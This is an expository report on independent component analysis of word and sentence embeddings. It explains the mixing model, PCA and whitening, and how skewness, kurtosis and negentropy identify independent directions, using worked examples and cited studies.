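# Independent component analysis of text embeddings

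## Text embeddings and the idea of unmixing them

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for data in which every observation consists of many numbers. It re-expresses the observations along new directions, chosen so that the value along one gives as little information as possible about the values along the others. In the usual example, several microphones record a room where several people are talking at once, and the goal is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. Researchers have applied ICA to text since about 2000, and more recently to embeddings, the vectors of numbers that language models use to represent words and sentences. People can't read meaning directly from these numbers, but researchers hope that each embedding is a sum of a few ingredients that a person could name.

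### Embeddings

An embedding is a vector of d numbers that a model assigns to a piece of text. A static word embedding gives each word in the vocabulary one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, trained static embeddings of 300 numbers per word with Skip-gram, a small network that learns to predict a word's neighbours. A contextual embedding depends on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The paper also uses BERT, a language model that produces a contextual embedding of 768 numbers for every token (a word or a fragment of one).

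One language model can supply both fixed and contextual token vectors. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) took two sets of vectors from GPT-2 Small. The first was its input table, which holds one fixed vector for each of 50,257 tokens. The second was a million vectors from each of its layers, computed at sampled positions in real documents with the preceding text as context. A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. It can be the average of the sentence's token vectors or the output of a network trained for the purpose. In a good model, the vector for "Rain stopped the match" lies close to the one for "Bad weather ended the game".

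### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

It is tempting to ask what the 17th number in an embedding stands for. Often it stands for nothing in particular, and the reason lies in how people train and compare embeddings. The basic comparison is the inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results; cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that rotates or reflects the space without stretching it, so that QᵀQ = I. Then for any two vectors u and v

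(Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv.

The vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.6. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99). Their inner product is still 0.6, but the first coordinate of v has changed from 0.6 to −0.14. A training objective that depends only on inner products therefore has the same value before and after the rotation, so it does not favor one set of axes over another.

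The freedom is even wider for the classic word embeddings. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the objectives of word2vec (the family that includes Skip-gram), GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis depend on a matrix of context vectors U and a matrix of word vectors V only through their product UV. Since UV = (UC⁻¹)(CV), any invertible matrix C turns one optimal solution into another. With 300 dimensions, C has 90,000 free entries, whereas a rotation has only 44,850 degrees of freedom. The rest stretch or shear the space, which changes the cosine similarities between words, because only rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling preserve them. In practice, the solution reached depends on chance. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of stability, treats the orientation of the space as random on every run,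 so it and the earlier work it reviews compare runs using quantities that a rotation cannot change.

The coordinates look about as uninformative as this argument predicts. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2024) showed people the four most extreme words at one end of a word2vec coordinate, together with one outsider. The annotators found the outsider in 31% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This small difference doesn't necessarily mean that training made the coordinate more meaningful than other directions, because words far out along any direction probably resemble each other a little.

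Newer models are a more complicated case, because the training algorithm can depend on the choice of axes even when the objective does not. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) studied Adam, a widely used optimiser that sets a separate step size for each coordinate using the squares of past gradients. Rotating coordinates before squaring them gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. If the starting point is rotated, plain gradient descent therefore follows a rotated copy of its original path, but Adam does not. Singh trained twin transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The twins remained indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the matrices that set their attention scores were 56% apart.

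Architecture also affects how arbitrary a model's axes are. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that layer normalisation breaks the rotational symmetry of a transformer because it rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor. According to *ARO* (2026), a variant called RMSNorm preserves the symmetry, provided that all the matrices connected to the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) are rotated together. The axes of a modern language model may therefore be less arbitrary than those of word2vec, though this does not mean that anyone can interpret them.

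### The mixing model

If the given axes have no special claim, one may look for better ones, and ICA starts from an assumption about where the data came from. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, in their 2001 textbook on the method, introduce it with three sources and three sensors, for instance three speakers and three microphones. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, with weights that depend on the distances. Writing s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the voices at one instant, the first microphone registers

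x₁ = m₁₁s₁ + m₁₂s₂ + m₁₃s₃,

and the other two do the same with weights of their own. In matrix form this is x = Ms. The mixing matrix M has one column per source, which lists how strongly that source reaches each microphone. Anyone who knew M could invert it and compute the voices as s = Wx, where W = M⁻¹ is the unmixing matrix. The trouble is that the microphones supply x and nothing else. ICA gets round this by searching for a W that makes the entries of Wx as independent of each other as possible, on the assumption that separate speakers make unrelated sounds.

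The search doesn't use the order of the instants, so it is easy to apply to text. Each coordinate of the embedding replaces a microphone, each word or text replaces an instant, and the sources become hidden properties such as "about cars" or "Italian". In the word vectors of Yamagiwa and colleagues, "ferrari" is roughly [cars] + [italian] and "kurosawa" is roughly [film] + [japanese].

An invented case in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the source "about cars" adds the direction (2, 1) and "Italian" adds (−1, 1). A word with 3 units of the first and 2 of the second has the embedding

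3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (4, 5).

Neither 4 nor 5 has any meaning alone. The inverse of this M has rows (1/3, 1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), and applying it to (4, 5) gives 3 and 2.

In the rest of this report, the matrix X has one row per word or text, and x is one such row written as a column after centring (subtracting the average embedding). A component is ICA's estimate of a source, and a word's value on a component is its score. Doubling a source while halving its column of M leaves x unchanged, so the scale of a source is arbitrary and is usually set to give a variance of 1. The sign and order of the components are also arbitrary. The unmixing matrix factors as W = RK, where K removes all correlation from the data (whitening) and R is a rotation, possibly with reflections. Many papers write A for M, and Liu and Han swap the meanings of W and R.

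The analogy with the room is limited because the sources in text embeddings, unlike the speakers, are not known to exist. A microphone held close to one speaker could check the recovered voice, but there is no separate recording of "Italian" to compare with a component. The labels [cars] and [italian] are simply the words with the highest scores on their components, and the model x = Ms is a hypothesis about embeddings with no known mixing process behind it. Musil and Mareček observe that ICA returns as many components as the user requests, up to the dimension of the data, and that if there are fewer real sources, the surplus components contain noise.

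### Describing the shape of a source

To search for independent directions, ICA needs to know how scores spread over all the words or texts. The mean μ is their average. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root σ is the standard deviation. The reference shape is the Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which is symmetric and puts about 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean. Its mean and variance determine it completely. For other distributions two further numbers are useful:

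- **Skewness** is the average of ((s − μ)/σ)³. Cubing keeps the sign, so a long tail on one side pulls the average away from zero. Any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment, the Gaussian included, has skewness 0.
- **Excess kurtosis** is the average of ((s − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3. Fourth powers give great weight to rare, extreme values, so heavy tails make it large. Subtracting 3 sets the Gaussian to 0. A flat distribution has −1.2, and the lowest possible value is −2.

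Properties of words tend to be far from Gaussian. A property that is present (1) in one word out of a hundred and absent (0) in the rest has a skewness of about 9.8 and an excess kurtosis of about 95. These large values come from very few words, and Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that a handful of extreme observations can largely determine an estimate of kurtosis.

Two sources also have a covariance, the average of (s₁ − μ₁)(s₂ − μ₂). It is positive if the two tend to be above their means together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Variables with zero covariance are uncorrelated. Independence is a much stronger condition. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, which means their joint probability factorises as p(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁)p(s₂).

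Two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. For example, let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². The mean of x is 0, so the covariance of x and y is the average of xy, or x³. Since x³ is also −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, that average is 0. Yet x and y are dependent, because x determines y. The probability that both are 0 is 1/3, while independence would require 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The covariance is also zero for any other x that is symmetric about zero, as long as the averages exist.

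Covariance does not detect the relation between x and y because it measures only linear relations, and here y = x². Independent variables remain uncorrelated after any transformation of each one separately, but squaring x gives y itself, so x and y are dependent. Zero covariance guarantees independence only when the variables are jointly Gaussian.

### From muscle signals to word counts

ICA grew out of a problem in physiology. In 1982 Hérault, Jutten and Ans were working on a simplified model of muscle contraction, in which two types of sensory signal each mixed the position and velocity of a moving joint, and the nervous system had to recover both. The technique, not yet called ICA, stayed mostly among French researchers for the rest of the decade. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined it in general terms as the search for a linear transformation that minimises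 the statistical dependence between components. The paper presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which imposes independence "only up to the second order", meaning that it makes the components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. Faster algorithms followed in the later 1990s, including FastICA, which most studies of embeddings use. Kolenda, Hansen and Sigurdsson applied ICA to the topics of documents in 2000, and within a few years Väyrynen, Honkela and Hyvärinen had applied it to single words, in work that led to *WordICA* (2010).

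Neural embeddings were not yet common, so Honkela and colleagues made their vectors by counting. They took 100 words, most of them frequent, from a mailing list archive containing 4.9 million words of text. They counted how often each of 2,000 common words came directly after each of these, then added one to each count and took the logarithm. They used ICA to extract ten components from the resulting vectors. One had its strongest scores on "will", "can", "may", "should", "would" and "must", although the program had no information about grammar. Another was strong for singular nouns. Plural nouns scored strongly on that component and on one other, while "science", "psychology" and "neuroscience" combined the singular-noun component with one for academic disciplines, largely as the mixing model predicts. However, the verb "include" was spread over several components, and the modal verbs shared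 no component with verbs in general. The team had also left out particles and similar words because their individual behavior was too distinctive.

A larger experiment used 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books to compare ICA with singular value decomposition (SVD), the matrix factorisation behind latent semantic analysis. Honkela and colleagues measured how well the best pair of features separated two grammatical categories, such as adjectives and verbs, and averaged the result over all pairs drawn from 58 categories. ICA's features separated the categories clearly better than SVD's. Features score higher on this measure when each lines up with one category, and ICA's advantage lies in that alignment. The two full sets of features hold the same information, because ICA only rotated the space that SVD found.

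## What PCA does with covariance, and what it leaves undecided

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to choose new axes for a cloud of points, and most ICA programs run it first. When the data are centred, it finds the same directions as singular value decomposition, which ICA outperformed in the Gutenberg experiment. PCA uses only variances and covariances, which determine about half of the unmixing matrix W.

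### Directions of greatest variance

Let the n rows of X be embeddings, already centred. Their covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/n has d rows and d columns, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For a vector e of length 1, an embedding x has the value eᵀx along e, and the variance of these values over the whole data set is eᵀΣe. PCA picks the e that makes this variance as large as possible. A Lagrange multiplier λ takes care of the condition eᵀe = 1, and setting the derivative of eᵀΣe − λ(eᵀe − 1) to zero gives

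2Σe − 2λe = 0, or Σe = λe.

So e must be an eigenvector of Σ, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. The variance along it is eᵀΣe = λeᵀe = λ, so the variance is greatest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Among the directions at right angles to the first, it is greatest along the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on down to the last. If the eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix E and the eigenvalues are on the diagonal of Λ, then Σ = EΛEᵀ.

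The same equation also follows from compression, where a few numbers represent a long vector. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks* looks for the directions that minimize the mean squared error of this representation. The squared length of x equals the squared length of its projection plus that of the remainder, so the directions that keep the most variance also minimize this error.

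A small case will serve for the rest of the section. Two uncorrelated sources, each with variance 1, mix through

M = [[2, 1], [1, 1]],

so one unit of the first source adds (2, 1) and one unit of the second adds (1, 1). *Independent vector analysis* (2025) gives the general rule that such sources produce data with covariance MMᵀ, which here is [[5, 3], [3, 2]]. Its eigenvalues are 6.85 and 0.15, with eigenvectors (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). The first principal component holds 98% of the total variance of 7.

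Neither eigenvector points in the direction of a source. The first is 32 degrees above the horizontal axis, between (2, 1) at 27 degrees and (1, 1) at 45, and the value along it is 2.23s₁ + 1.38s₂, which mixes both sources. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) shows a similar case, in which two sharply peaked sources form an X-shaped cloud and the direction of greatest variance follows neither arm. PCA does recover the sources if the columns of M are at right angles and differ in length, because those columns are then the eigenvectors of MMᵀ, but the mixing model doesn't require M to have this form.

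### Whitening

Whitening takes PCA one step further, by dividing the value along each principal component by its standard deviation. In matrix form the whitened vector is z = Kx with K = Λ^(−1/2)Eᵀ, and its covariance is

KΣKᵀ = Λ^(−1/2)EᵀEΛEᵀEΛ^(−1/2) = I.

Every coordinate of z now has variance 1, and no two are correlated. In the small case, whitening shrinks the long direction of the cloud by a factor of 2.62 and stretches the short one by the same factor.

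It also simplifies the mixing. Multiplying K by M gives

KM = [[0.85, 0.53], [−0.53, 0.85]],

whose columns have length 1 and meet at a right angle. This is no accident of the numbers, since (KM)(KM)ᵀ = KMMᵀKᵀ = KΣKᵀ = I for any invertible M. The whitened data z = (KM)s are therefore a rotated (and perhaps reflected) copy of the sources, and the only thing missing is the matrix R that turns them back. Here R is the transpose of KM, and RK = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] is exactly M⁻¹. That calculation used M, of course, which ICA does not have.

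Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, explain why ICA can search only matrices of the form RK. Independent variables are always uncorrelated, so a W that leaves correlations in the scores cannot be right. The restriction also helps computationally because, according to Hyvärinen (2013) in *Independent component analysis*, optimisation tends to be faster and more stable over orthogonal matrices than over all matrices.

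### The undecided rotation

Whitening does not reveal R, because white data stay white however one turns them. If z has covariance I and R is orthogonal, then

Cov(Rz) = R Cov(z) Rᵀ
= RIRᵀ = RRᵀ = I.

The same ambiguity shows up in the mixing matrix. Rotating the sources by an orthogonal Q before mixing them replaces M with MQ, and (MQ)(MQ)ᵀ = MQQᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ. With a rotation of 45 degrees,

MQ = [[2.12, −0.71], [1.41, 0]].

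Its covariance is again [[5, 3], [3, 2]]. Someone with only the covariance could not tell whether the sources add (2, 1) and (1, 1), or (2.12, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0), or one of infinitely many other pairs.

Shlens explains the loss by using the singular value decomposition, which exists for any matrix, to split M into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. The first rotation, which is applied directly to the sources, cancels in the product MMᵀ. The stretch and the second rotation can still be recovered from the covariance.

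*Independent component analysis via nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation* (2012) counts the parameters that covariance leaves undecided. W has d² entries. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it supplies only d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. The remaining d(d − 1)/2 parameters specify a rotation in d dimensions. In two dimensions, the covariance fixes three of the four parameters, and the fourth is the angle of rotation. For 300-dimensional embeddings, W has 90,000 entries, of which the covariance fixes the equivalent of 45,150 and the rotation accounts for the other 44,850. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that "Whitening is only half ICA", and by this count whitening determines slightly more than half of the parameters.

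The rotation that PCA leaves undecided can determine whether the variables are independent. Hyvärinen gives the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. The two variables are uncorrelated but dependent, since if the first is −1, the second must be 0. Multiplying all the values by √2 makes the variances 1, so the data are white. Rotating the data by 45 degrees then moves the four points to (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the two coordinates are as independent as separate tosses of a fair coin. The covariance matrix is I both before and after the rotation, so choosing the rotated version requires higher moments such as kurtosis.

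### ZCA and other ways to whiten

Since rotation never spoils whiteness, there are infinitely many whitening matrices for the same data. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, write all of them as QΣ^(−1/2) with Q orthogonal, and compare five that statisticians use. PCA whitening has Q = Eᵀ. Taking Q = I gives ZCA whitening, short for zero-phase component analysis:

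K = Σ^(−1/2) = EΛ^(−1/2)Eᵀ.

This turns the data to the principal axes, rescales them there and turns them back again.

ZCA is attractive because it changes the data least. Kessy and colleagues show that the average squared distance between a centred vector and its whitened version is d − 2 tr(QΣ^(1/2)) + tr(Σ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the middle term depends on Q, and the distance is smallest when Q = I, which gives ZCA. In the small case, the distance is 3.0 for ZCA and 3.9 for PCA whitening. *Isotropy Matters* (2024) applies a modified version, Soft-ZCA, to embeddings for code search. Plain whitening greatly stretches any direction with a tiny variance, whatever it contains, so Soft-ZCA adds a constant ε to every eigenvalue before taking the inverse square root. This limits the stretch in any direction to a factor of 1/√ε but leaves the data not quite white.

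ZCA is not a substitute for ICA. In the small example, it recovers the two sources exactly only because M happens to be symmetric with positive eigenvalues, which makes it equal to Σ^(1/2). If the true mixing matrix were the rotated one, MQ, the covariance and the ZCA matrix would be the same, but the output would be (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2, each an equal mixture of the two sources. ZCA also preserves any arbitrariness in the original axes, because rotating the embeddings beforehand rotates the output.

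### PCA and ICA in use

PCA ranks its directions by eigenvalue, which gives each direction's share of the variance, so a user who wants ten axes takes the first ten. ICA scores all have variance 1, so ranking the components requires another measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted their 300 components by skewness. Musil and Mareček regard the lack of rank as a merit for describing words, because a meaning is then treated as a set of features without assuming that some matter more than others.

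Principal components are always at right angles in the original space. ICA's directions can have any angle between them there, such as the 18 degrees between (2, 1) and (1, 1), and become perpendicular only after whitening. If two properties of words shift embeddings in similar directions, ICA can give each property its own component, while PCA's axes can match at most one of the two directions.

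PCA is more predictable than ICA. As long as no two eigenvalues are equal, its answer is unique except for signs. *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets* contrasts this with ICA, whose optimisation problem can have several local solutions, so that the result depends on where the search starts. But PCA is sensitive to units. Multiplying one coordinate by ten turns the first principal component toward it, whereas the sources in the ICA model stay the same and W changes to compensate. For this reason, Kessy and colleagues prefer to scale every coordinate to variance 1 before PCA.

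### What happens to cosine similarity

Centring changes cosine similarity, which many uses of embeddings rely on. The vectors (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a cosine of 0.995, but if the average embedding is (10, 10), centring turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. The effect is milder in real embeddings. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that none of the several sets of word vectors they examined had an average near zero. In their Skip-gram vectors, the average vector had length 1.25, while single words had a mean length of 2.32. The average inner product of two words drawn at random is the squared length of the mean vector, here 1.56, or about 29% of 2.32². Unrelated words therefore look somewhat alike before centring.

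Rescaling also changes cosines. In the small example, the embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.95 before whitening and 0 after it. The final rotation leaves cosines unchanged because rotations preserve inner products. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that any task that relies on inner products therefore gives the same results with every whitened version of the data, whether it comes from PCA, ZCA or ICA. So if ICA embeddings that keep all their components do better than the original embeddings on a test of cosine similarity, the improvement comes from centring and whitening.

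### What the leading principal components encode

In word embeddings, the directions with the most variance are strongly related to word frequency. The relation was clear when Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their values on the top two principal components and coloured them by frequency. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, ran PCA on the GloVe vectors of the successive words in novels and scientific books. They removed the 100 most frequent words of each text because the leading component had at first mostly separated "the", "of" and "and" from rarer words with more content.

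Subject matter then began to appear. In *War and Peace* the first component still had rare transliterated names such as "gerasim" and "nikolaevich" at one end, which the pair attribute to GloVe placing rare words at the edge of the cloud. The second set "regiment", "infantry" and "cavalry" against "really", "yourself" and "feel". The third ran from "walked", "sat" and "feet" to "principles", "renounce" and "obligations". These contrasts are readable but account for little of the variance. The first two components held 7.0% and 4.2% of it, and the first ten together held 27%. The components also join things that have no obvious connection. The second treats military and conversational words as opposites, although there is no reason why a more conversational word should be less military.

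Yamagiwa and colleagues also found frequency in the top few principal components of their Skip-gram vectors, but no pronounced frequency bias in the ICA components of the same vectors. Since one set of scores is a rotation of the other, the information about frequency must still be in the ICA components, but no single component isolates it.

Mu and Viswanath's remedy was to subtract the mean and then delete the leading components, about one for every hundred dimensions. They compared cosine similarities with human ratings on seven collections of word pairs, for both word2vec and GloVe, and agreement rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The gains were small for word2vec and larger for GloVe, where the correlation on the SimLex collection rose from 0.41 to 0.45. *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2020) warns against making this a general rule, because frequency is useful in tasks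 such as information retrieval, where function words must be distinguished from content words. It also notes that later experiments did not always find an improvement.

PCA also tends to find part of speech, but how early it appears among the components depends on the task the model was trained for. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019) compared Czech embeddings from several networks by correlating each principal component with word classes. In the encoder of a Czech-English translation system without attention, the first component separated verbs from nouns, and did so again when Musil retrained the network from other random starting points. In the decoder of the English-Czech system, the first component separated adjectives from nouns, and the second set verbs apart. In word2vec vectors trained on the same Czech text, word class appeared only in components three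 to five, where the verbs formed several clusters, including one almost entirely of infinitives and another of modal verbs.

A small classifier could predict a word's part of speech with 95% accuracy from either the word2vec vectors or the translation encoder's embeddings, so the difference was not in how much of this information they contained. Musil and Mareček later called verbs against nouns a typical first component, which fits the encoder better than word2vec. Embeddings from a third kind of network, trained to judge whether film reviews were favourable, had no noticeable correlation with word class. Their first component ran from words like "stupidity" to words like "brilliant", and their second measured intensity. The order of the principal components thus indicates which features account for the most variance in a given embedding space, rather than which features it contains.

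### When PCA is the better tool

PCA is well suited to compression because keeping the top k principal components gives the smallest mean squared error of any method that reduces a centred vector to k linear measurements and rebuilds it linearly. That error equals the sum of the eigenvalues left out. In the small example, keeping one principal component loses 0.15 of the total variance of 7, or 2%. Keeping only the first source and rebuilding x as s₁ × (2, 1) loses the squared length of (1, 1), which is 2, or 29% of the variance. Keeping only the second source loses 71%.

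That same efficiency can cause problems when PCA is followed by ICA. Many users first reduce the number of dimensions with PCA. In the two-source example, this would leave only the number 2.23s₁ + 1.38s₂, from which no method can recover both sources. The discarded component held only 2% of the variance, but it was necessary for separating them.

Low squared error doesn't guarantee that a compressed embedding keeps what a user cares about. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 300-dimensional static embeddings on Wikipedia, with separate vectors for a word's uses as noun, verb and so on. In samples of 813 verbs and 813 nouns of medium frequency, holding 90% of the variance took 179 dimensions for verbs and 182 for nouns, so the variance was spread over many directions. Cutting to 100 dimensions with a single PCA for the whole vocabulary lowered the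 correlation with human ratings of verb similarity from 0.37 to 0.29. With a separate PCA for each part of speech, it fell only to 0.34.

The separate PCAs did worse, however, at matching related words across parts of speech. Xue and colleagues also used each verb to search for a noun derived from it, as "decision" is from "decide", and averaged one over the rank of the right noun. The full embeddings scored 0.48, the single PCA 0.40 and the separate ones 0.25. In both tests the PCAs gave common words more weight, and most of the drop from 0.40 to 0.25 came from combining that weighting with the split by part of speech. With all words weighted equally, the separate PCAs scored 0.40 and the single one 0.43. PCA minimises the squared error over the data and weights it is given, so it first discards relations that contribute little to that error.

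## Why skewness and kurtosis can find directions that covariance cannot

After whitening, ICA still has to find the rotation R that turns the data back into the sources. Covariance can't identify R, because it is the same for every rotation of white data, but the average third and fourth powers of the scores change as the axes turn. For independent sources, at least one of these averages is usually most extreme when an axis lines up with a source.

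### Turning an axis between two sources

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources with mean 0 and variance 1. In the whitened plane, an axis at angle t from the first source gives each text the score

y = as₁ + bs₂, with a = cos(t) and b = sin(t).

The variance of y is a² + b² = 1 at every angle. For the skewness, write E for an average and expand the cube:

E[y³] = a³E[s₁³] + 3a²b E[s₁²s₂] + 3ab² E[s₁s₂²] + b³E[s₂³].

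Because the sources are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so E[s₁²s₂] = E[s₁²]E[s₂] = 1 × 0 = 0. The other mixed term vanishes in the same way. If the sources have skewness g₁ and g₂, then

skewness of y = cos³(t)g₁ + sin³(t)g₂.

In the fourth power, every term with a lone s₁ or s₂ again averages to zero, which leaves

E[y⁴] = a⁴E[s₁⁴] + 6a²b² + b⁴E[s₂⁴].

Let k₁ and k₂ be the excess kurtoses, so that E[s₁⁴] = k₁ + 3 and E[s₂⁴] = k₂ + 3. The right-hand side becomes a⁴k₁ + b⁴k₂ + 3(a² + b²)². The last bracket is 1, and subtracting 3 gives

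excess kurtosis of y = cos⁴(t)k₁ + sin⁴(t)k₂.

The squares of the cosine and sine always add up to 1, so variance doesn't depend on the angle, but their fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless the axis lies along one of the sources. With u = cos²(t), the kurtosis of y is u²k₁ + (1 − u)²k₂. If k₁ and k₂ are both positive, this curve bends upward and is highest at its ends, u = 0 and u = 1, where y is one source alone. If one is positive and the other negative, the kurtosis moves steadily from k₂ to k₁ as u goes from 0 to 1, so its absolute value still peaks at both ends. Hyvärinen and Oja note that the argument extends to any number of sources, with two peaks for each because s and −s are equally far from Gaussian.

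### A feature present in one text in a hundred

Suppose that each source is a yes-or-no feature, such as "mentions a court case", that 1% of texts have. After standardising, a text with the feature scores 9.95 and a text without it scores −0.10. With a second, independent feature of the same kind, the formulas give:

| Angle from the first feature | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
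| 0° | 1 | 9.85 | 95.0 |
| 15° | 1 | 9.05 | 83.1 |
| 30° | 1 | 7.63 | 59.4 |
| 45° | 1 | 6.96 | 47.5 |

Past 45 degrees, skewness and kurtosis rise again as the axis approaches the second feature. On the 45-degree axis, the roughly 2% of texts with exactly one of the features score about 7, while on a feature's own axis, the 1% of texts with that feature score nearly 10. The variance is the same on both axes, but skewness and kurtosis use higher powers of the scores, which give more weight to the rarer, larger ones. Turning the axis 45 degrees the other way gives the difference between the two features. The kurtosis there is again 47.5, but the skewness is zero because the two long tails point in opposite directions.

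The contrast grows as more features are mixed. An equal mixture of 100 such features gives each a weight of 0.1, so the skewness is 100 × 0.1³ × 9.85 = 0.985 and the excess kurtosis is 100 × 0.1⁴ × 95.0 = 0.95. Mixing n features equally divides the skewness by √n and the excess kurtosis by n. This is an example of the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent variables of similar size is close to Gaussian, whatever their individual distributions. A random direction in the space of 300 such features has an average excess kurtosis of about 0.94, compared with 95 along any single feature.

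Components of real embeddings do have heavy tails. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA on fastText vectors (another kind of static word embedding) for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, and every component in every language had positive excess kurtosis. The median excess kurtosis was 30 for English and 12 for Chinese, which had the lowest median of the seven. But a yes-or-no feature is too simple a model of these components. Its squared skewness always equals its excess kurtosis plus 2, so one with an excess kurtosis of 30 would have a skewness of about 5.7. The English components had a median skewness of only 1.84, which suggests that many of them have some extreme words at both ends.

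### Features that one moment misses

A yes-or-no feature present in a fraction p of texts has

skewness = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)) and excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

A feature present in a fraction p of texts has zero excess kurtosis when p(1 − p) = 1/6, which happens at p = 0.211. The feature takes only two values, but its excess kurtosis matches that of a Gaussian. With two such features, the excess kurtosis at angle t, cos⁴(t)k₁ + sin⁴(t)k₂, is zero for every t, so a search based on kurtosis alone cannot find the features' directions. Skewness can, because it is √2 (about 1.41) along each feature, 1 along their sum and 0 along their difference.

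Skewness cannot identify features that are present in half of all texts, because it is zero at every angle. Kurtosis still can, since the excess kurtosis is −2 along each feature and −1 halfway between them. As with the two fair coins in the previous section, the right axes have the lowest kurtosis instead of the highest. A search therefore has to use the absolute value or the square of the kurtosis, unless the sign of the kurtosis is known beforehand.

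### Mutual information and negentropy

A general objective should respond to dependence of any kind. Mutual information does this. For scores y₁ to y_d it is

I = H(y₁) + … + H(y_d) − H(y₁, …, y_d),

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p. It is zero when the scores are independent and positive otherwise. In the four-point example of the previous section, each coordinate starts out as 0 half the time and as √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The pair has four equally likely values, or 2 bits, so the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. After the 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is a fair coin with an entropy of 1 bit. The pair still has 2 bits, and the mutual information is zero.

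Rotating continuous data also leaves the joint entropy unchanged, because it moves the points without packing them more tightly or spreading them out. Making the scores as independent as possible therefore means making the sum of their separate entropies as small as possible. Of all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy. Negentropy is the shortfall from that maximum:

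J(y) = H(Gaussian with the variance of y) − H(y).

It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. Substituting it into the formula for mutual information gives

I = J(z) − (J(y₁) + … + J(y_d)),

where J(z) is the negentropy of the whole whitened vector, which no rotation can change. Hyvärinen and Oja use this relation to justify what the central limit theorem only suggests. As long as the scores stay uncorrelated, minimising their dependence and maximising their total distance from a Gaussian are the same problem. If the mixing model is false, the search still returns strongly non-Gaussian directions. Statisticians call that search projection pursuit, and it makes no claim that the directions correspond to independent sources.

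### Contrast functions

Negentropy is hard to use directly because it requires the whole density of each score. Comon instead expanded mutual information in cumulants, which are combinations of moments of increasing order. For a standardised score, the classical approximation of this kind is

J(y) ≈ skewness²/12 + (excess kurtosis)²/48.

The approximation is rough enough to rank two standard distributions in the wrong order. A flat distribution has a true negentropy of 0.18 (in natural units), but the approximation gives 0.03. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has a true negentropy of 0.07, but the approximation gives 0.19.

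The formula is also sensitive to extreme values, because kurtosis is. If one text in 10,000 has a score of 20, perhaps because it is corrupted, it adds 16 to the average fourth power, which is more than five times the Gaussian value of 3.

In *New Approximations of Differential Entropy for Independent Component Analysis and Projection Pursuit*, Hyvärinen replaced the powers with functions that grow no faster than the square. ICA programs usually take one such contrast function G and measure

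(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. The most common choice is G(y) = log cosh(y). Near zero it behaves like y²/2, and far from zero like |y| − 0.69. The text with a score of 20 adds only 0.002 to its average. If the density p of the source were known, the best function would be −log p, whose average is the entropy itself. Log cosh is, apart from a constant, the −log p of a density proportional to 1/cosh(y), which is more peaked and heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. It therefore suits sources that are near zero for most texts and large for a few.

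For the 1% feature, the log cosh contrast is 0.077 along the feature and 0.057 at 45 degrees to a second one, so it leads to the same axes as the moments. Other frequencies are less favourable:

| Share of texts with the feature | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Log cosh contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.85 | 95.0 | 0.077 |
| 10% | 2.67 | 5.1 | 0.009 |
| 21% | 1.41 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 | 0.0035 |

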